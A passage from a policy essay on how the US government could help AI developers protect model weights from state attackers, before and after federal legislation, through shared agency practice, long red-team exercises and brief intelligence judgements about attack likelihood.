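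Congress would have to pass the law first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed American and foreign attempts to regulate advanced AI up to June 2026. The strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice had become law. A specification that followed existing practice would add very little, because it would describe the attackers that companies already defend against.

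According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has asked Congress for a federal law that adopts recent and pending state rules from California, New York and Illinois, prevents states from adding others, and strengthens CAISI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how demanding those national rules are. A stronger CAISI could eventually specify an attacker for developers to defend against, but none of the proposal's three aims requires developers to withstand one.

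The government could write the specification, and it is the only body with a reason to cover harm to anyone other than the developer. But it cannot yet require developers to follow it, and they are already building data centres.

### Passing on the practice without the reasons

Agencies could give developers a lot of help before any law passes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods, but points out that agencies can still share what they have learned from running their own facilities at various levels of cybersecurity. An agency that has kept foreign spies out of a building for decades has already turned much of its intelligence into rules about doors, visitors, telephones and passwords.

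The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centers agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. A trial would be useful even to a developer that disagreed with some of the guidelines, because engineers could measure how much each safeguard costs and how much it slows the work. The developer could then replace a guess like $200 million with a measured figure.

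Government practice doesn't transfer perfectly to AI developers. A secret facility serves a small number of vetted users, while a popular AI model answers questions from millions of strangers. CSET says that protecting models in such wide use is a difficult technical problem that could take years to solve. When Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's recommended measures with existing official standards, they found no detailed standard for several, including ways to monitor access to model weights. A developer that copies a practice without knowing the reason for it also can't tell when it has stopped mattering.

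Testing avoids some of these difficulties. The Pentagon's Cyber Assessment Program works with intelligence agencies so that its mock attackers can use classified reports about real ones. CISA's testers once spent eight months imitating a skilled state attacker against one federal agency. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months. If the red-team exercises mentioned in section 4(c) ran for eight months, a developer would learn whether its defences work and how long they hold. That would help it estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, which the invented example assumed.

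The developer cannot find out by testing how likely a state is to make an attempt, so it still needs a judgement from people who can see the intelligence. That judgement can be very short. The developer could work out how likely an attempt must be for a defence to pay for itself, then ask an official whether the actual chance is above or below that figure. An answer of "above 4 percent" would reveal far less than a report on an agency's officers and methods, and it could fit in a tear line. If a fusion center like the one Hersman proposes ever opens, its cleared staff could also ask follow-up questions.

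The developer would have to trust the official's answer, and the official might not be able to give one. Intelligence analysts seldom know a probability to within a few percentage points, so the most they can honestly say might be "probably above, but we are not sure." Even that would be a reason to build the defence if the developer's outside experts had estimated 1, 3 and 12 percent.
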